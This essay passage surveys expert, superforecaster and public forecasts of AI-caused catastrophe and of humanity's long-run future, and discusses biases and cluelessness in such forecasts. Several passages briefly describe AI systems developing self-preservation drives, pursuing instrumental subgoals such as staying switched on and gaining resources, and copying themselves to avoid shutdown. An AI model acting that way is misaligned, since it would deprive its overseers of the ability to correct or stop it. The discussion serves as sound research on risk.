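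| Is it good to create happy people? | Moral | Moral argument |

It is impossible to say what share of the disagreement comes from values, because values and forecasts multiply each other's effects. In the original distribution, suppose the chance of a strongly negative future rises from 2% to 10%, with the extra 8% taken from mediocre futures. If only the strongly negative futures receive extra weight, the expected values are:

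| Weight on strongly negative futures | 2% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 5.6 | −34.8 |

The gloomier forecast and the greater weight together make the future very bad on average, but neither alone makes it bad. An optimist and a pessimist at opposite corners of this table could agree on whether the future is good on average by settling either the forecast or the weight.

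## What do forecasters expect, and how confident can anyone be?

Nobody can work out from moral argument alone whether a strongly negative future has a 2% or a 10% chance. Researchers have asked thousands of people for probabilities of good and bad outcomes, but mostly about AI and this century, so the answers only indirectly show what people expect of the long run. Someone could expect humanity to survive until 2100 but have a mediocre future afterwards, or expect AI to do great good for decades and then help a tyrant to rule forever.

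### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

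Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, meaning one as bad as extinction. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Across all respondents, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

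This question was about the long run, but its categories don't match the scale from catastrophic to near-best. Its example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing. The common-sense utopia would easily meet that description, even if it were worth less than half as much as the best feasible future. The 68% expected more good than bad, which is a much weaker forecast than utopia.

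The wording of a question can also change the answer. About half of the respondents gave a probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Almost any such event would be extremely bad, so it should be no more likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Yet its mean probability was nearly twice the mean for extremely bad outcomes, even though that more general question asked people to assume very advanced AI would arrive. Naming a particular disaster may make it seem more likely. Forecasts of AI progress also depended on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a collection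 of tasks.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 replies. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

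The doubling sounds more dramatic than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 out of 101 people say 5% and the other 50 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if one person switches from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question had already answered at least 10%, so only a few more had to do so for the median to double.

Experts were also worried about AI before recent systems appeared. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. A smaller survey from October 2026 suggests a similar level of worry. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, of whom 48.5% expected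 AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. These are shares of people rather than probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-in-three figure.

All of these results depend on who replies. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend such events are probably already more worried than average. The AI Impacts surveys used a better method, inviting everyone who had published at certain venues, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates in 2023. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

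Respondents who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% preferred the current speed.

### More benefit and more danger

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of over 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

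Later rounds compared two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the dangers, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits. A global catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert's forecasts were:

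| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe related to AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expected rapid progress to bring much better health and about five times the risk of catastrophe this century. They did not expect it to make people much happier. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced.

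They also saw a danger to democracy. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would be classed as authoritarian too by 2040. Experts who expected a larger shift toward authoritarianism pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, similar to the argument that rulers could use machines to govern without consent.

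Forecasts of "catastrophe" can look contradictory when they use different thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, where losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The Institute's threshold is over 800 million deaths, so an expert could give 10% in one study and 0.1% in the other without contradicting themselves.

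A median also hides how much experts differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. Someone who relied on a single expert's stated uncertainty would therefore miss about half of the variation.

### Superforecasters against domain experts

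The Institute had already found large disagreements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 6%. Grace and colleagues report the forecasts for extinction caused by AI:

| Group | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% |
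| Experts on AI | 3% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| 15 experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% |

Superforecasters have proved they can predict elections and wars a year or two ahead, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Experts know more about particular dangers, but they may have chosen to study those dangers because they already thought them serious. The tournament offered rewards for persuasive arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much.

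Some of the tournament's questions about AI now have answers. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to test results that AI systems later achieved. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

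Those results count against anyone who was relaxed about AI because they expected slow progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because a superforecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will be powerful but right that powerful AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Faster progress than expected would also make all the forecasts about AI tests too low at once, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than several independent ones.

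Superforecasters have since made bolder forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how often they complete tasks that would take a human expert a given amount of time. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete tasks that take an expert 3.5 hours with 80% success. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

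### Bringing the two sides together

Such disagreements may arise simply because people haven't listened to each other carefully enough. In April and May 2023, the Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, included 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible.

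The participants had eight weeks to read, make forecasts and argue in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. But their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
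| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started to get more attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent global tyranny with a large population and a rich economy would not count, although it might destroy most of the future's value. People who feared such a future more than extinction could therefore give existential catastrophe a low probability without being optimistic.

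The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, but would lower this to 6.2% if an event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance, the probability-weighted average of the two estimates is still 25%. The person knows their estimate will change but not in which direction.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Questions about the economy and most AI capabilities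 were even less useful. The sceptics mainly wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help to create lethal technologies, while the concerned group was more interested in research on aligning AI with human goals.

### A thousand years instead of a hundred

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. They estimated the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or push average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

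Part of this agreement comes from the broader question, which included bad outcomes short of extinction. But the groups also disagreed about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. People who look like optimists in a survey about 2100 may therefore be much less optimistic about the long run.

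The study traced the rest of the disagreement to more general assumptions. Sceptics thought rapid extinction was unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants expected a more intelligent species to be dangerous to a less intelligent one, since many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

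Small differences in how people judge each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose five things must all happen before AI can destroy humanity. Someone who gives each a 72% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk at about 19%. Someone who gives each a 26% chance puts it at about 0.12%. The estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of three, but the final estimates differ by a factor of about 160. Changing someone's mind about a single step would remove only a small part of this gap.

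Personality might also play a role. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait. It is more revealing that participants in both groups said they might change their minds if their peers did. This could be conformity, or a sensible response to learning that people they trust have found a good reason to do so.

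The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it suggests that the two sides wouldn't agree even if they talked for longer. Averaging their forecasts doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5%.

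### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Another explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments they reject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published at a leading conference. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which we could turn off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and wanted researchers to be more cautious.

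The second group tended to know more about AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Among those who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

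Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other.

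Two experiments also suggest that more information alone does not persuade sceptics. Field gave each participant a short text, usually a warning about AI or other dangerous technology, and found no clear change in their views. That may be too little reading to change an expert's mind, but the sceptics in the Institute's study spent about 80 hours on the subject and their views changed just as little.

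AI researchers, too, often attribute the other side's views to ignorance. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Both groups might be partly right, because knowing how today's systems work is different from knowing the arguments about future ones. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

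The survey respondents also agreed with each other more than the two clusters suggest. Although 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Field's sample was small, though, and only about 10% of the people he contacted replied. About ten of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most came from the same fellowship programme that supported his research.

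### Biases towards hope and fear

Psychologists have found biases that might make people too hopeful or too gloomy. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their own prospects with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves about 15% more likely than others to experience good events and about 20% less likely to experience bad ones. If people are similarly optimistic about humanity's future, they may underestimate the risk of disaster.

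But the survey method may produce part of this effect. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that most people really do have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune. Suppose 95 people in 100 have no risk of a disease and the other five are certain to get it. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people can truthfully say theirs is below average. If the survey doesn't let the other five say how far above average they are, the group will look too optimistic even though nobody is wrong.

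People are also usually more hopeful about their own lives than about society. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys in which people from at least 60 countries said that morality was getting worse. But when people rated the behaviour of those around them, their ratings stayed roughly the same over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present and remember the past as better than it was. If so, people may underestimate moral progress, though steady ratings could also mean that their standards rose.

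Negativity bias is the tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. Stuart Soroka and colleagues measured the heart rate and skin response of over 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched the news, and found stronger reactions to negative stories on average. But individuals varied widely, and many showed no such bias. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments with about 105,000 versions of headlines. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of readers who clicked by about 2.3%, for example from 1.50% to about 1.53%. Even a small effect like this can matter if editors choose thousands of headlines with it in mind.

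These biases push in different directions, and none of the studies tested forecasts of the distant future. The biases also seem much too small to explain why one group of careful people puts a risk at 0.12% and another at 20%. Both optimists and pessimists have reason to check their own judgement, but we can't tell from the psychology which of them is closer to the truth.

### Are we clueless about the distant future?

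Some philosophers doubt that anyone can forecast the long-run effects of what we do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves notes that even trivial acts can have enormous effects. If you help someone across a road, you may slightly change when they meet other people, and eventually which children are born. One of those children's descendants might start a war, but so might a descendant of the children who would have been born if you hadn't helped. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so Greaves thinks you can ignore these possibilities.

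Greaves is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are good reasons on both sides. Saving children's lives in a poor country, for example, affects how fast its population grows, and a larger population might strain the country's resources or might give it more workers and inventors. We have evidence for each effect but no clear way to weigh one against the other, so we can't assume they cancel out.

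The value of preventing extinction may be just as hard to judge. People aim at good outcomes more often than at bad ones, but they may also create vast numbers of minds that can't protect themselves. Suppose survival leads either to a good future worth 100 or to a bad one worth −50, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of the good one between 20% and 60%. The expected value of survival could then be anywhere from −20 to +40. A person who insists on a single probability, such as 45%, gets a positive value, but because of the figure they chose rather than the evidence.

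In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that if our probabilities are this vague, the total consequences may give us no reason to prefer a charity that hands out malaria nets to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Many people will take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. But we can also prefer the nets because of the lives they save now, without any view about their effects in a million years.

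### Where does optimism come from?

*Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* applies this doubt to the belief that humanity's survival will be good in the long run. Reaching that belief requires weighing many considerations, including arguments nobody has yet thought of and what aliens might do with the same resources. Two experts could know all the same arguments and still disagree because they weigh them differently. Their conclusions then depend on a judgement call, an intuition that no further argument supports.

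The essay next considers an evolutionary debunking argument against such intuitions. Evolution may have favoured people who felt that humanity should survive and multiply, whether or not the feeling was correct, because they had more children. If this is the best explanation of the intuition, the intuition is poor evidence.

The essay makes a more cautious claim than its title suggests. It says that the argument is valid, but only as strong as the evidence that optimism evolved in this way, and the essay does not provide that evidence. The argument doesn't support pessimism either, just as a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees gives no evidence about whether the temperature is 20 degrees.

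One reader replied that it is easy to invent a similar story for any belief. For example, pessimism might have helped our ancestors notice danger, and having no opinion about the distant future might have saved them effort. The author answered that someone who wants a smaller future population is still less likely to leave descendants than someone who wants a larger one. The reader doubted that such beliefs are heritable, or that our ancestors had views about the distant future for evolution to select. The reader also pointed out that many people consider creating happy lives neutral, which is surprising if evolution has given us a strong intuition in favour of more people.

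This seems a strong reply to the evolutionary story, but the intuition might be unreliable for other reasons. For example, people who work on preventing extinction would find it painful to conclude that their work does no good. Pessimism might also have unreliable sources, such as depression, reading too much bad news, or belonging to a group that admires gloomy opinions, and these would be just as good a reason to distrust it.

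In the same discussion, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected more broadly that if people can't justifiably believe anything that depends on a judgement call, they can't even be sure the world outside their minds exists. He thinks we have to make judgement calls and should try to make them well. The author replied that the essay only asks whether these particular judgements are reliable.

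The author has a point, because people learn good judgement by finding out when they are wrong. A doctor sees which patients recover, and a weather forecaster sees whether it rains, but nobody has seen how a civilisation like ours turns out after a million years. Even the tournament's superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, badly misjudged AI progress over three years. Chappell's objection shows that we may rely on judgement, but not that anyone's judgement about the distant future deserves much confidence.

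### Choosing without a reliable forecast

People still have to act despite this uncertainty. A government that spends nothing on preventing pandemics because it can't predict the next million years is making a choice that affects its citizens. In the example with values of 100 and −50, survival has a positive expected value if the chance of a good future is more than one in three. Anyone who works to prevent extinction purely for the sake of the long-run future is acting as if the chance is above that threshold, even if they refuse to name a number. Stating the estimate at least lets other people criticise it.

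Some choices look good across the whole range of estimates. Suppose one policy raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and another makes bad futures less bad, raising their value from −50 to −40. If the chance of a good future is between 20% and 60%, the survival policy is worth between −0.2 and +0.4. The other policy is worth between +4 and +8 if humanity survives, so it is an improvement at either end of the range. This would favour work such as preventing torture and improving cooperation between rivals. But complex cluelessness can apply here too, because a treaty that prevents one war might also help a tyrant stay in power.

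Disagreements about the odds may also matter less for policy than they seem to. Several sceptics in the Institute's study disagreed with the concerned group far more about the odds than about whether the danger deserved attention. They considered even a 1% risk far too high, and one said the policy response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance.

Most of the questions in that study will be answered by 2030, and the answers will show which group was better at forecasting AI a few years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.
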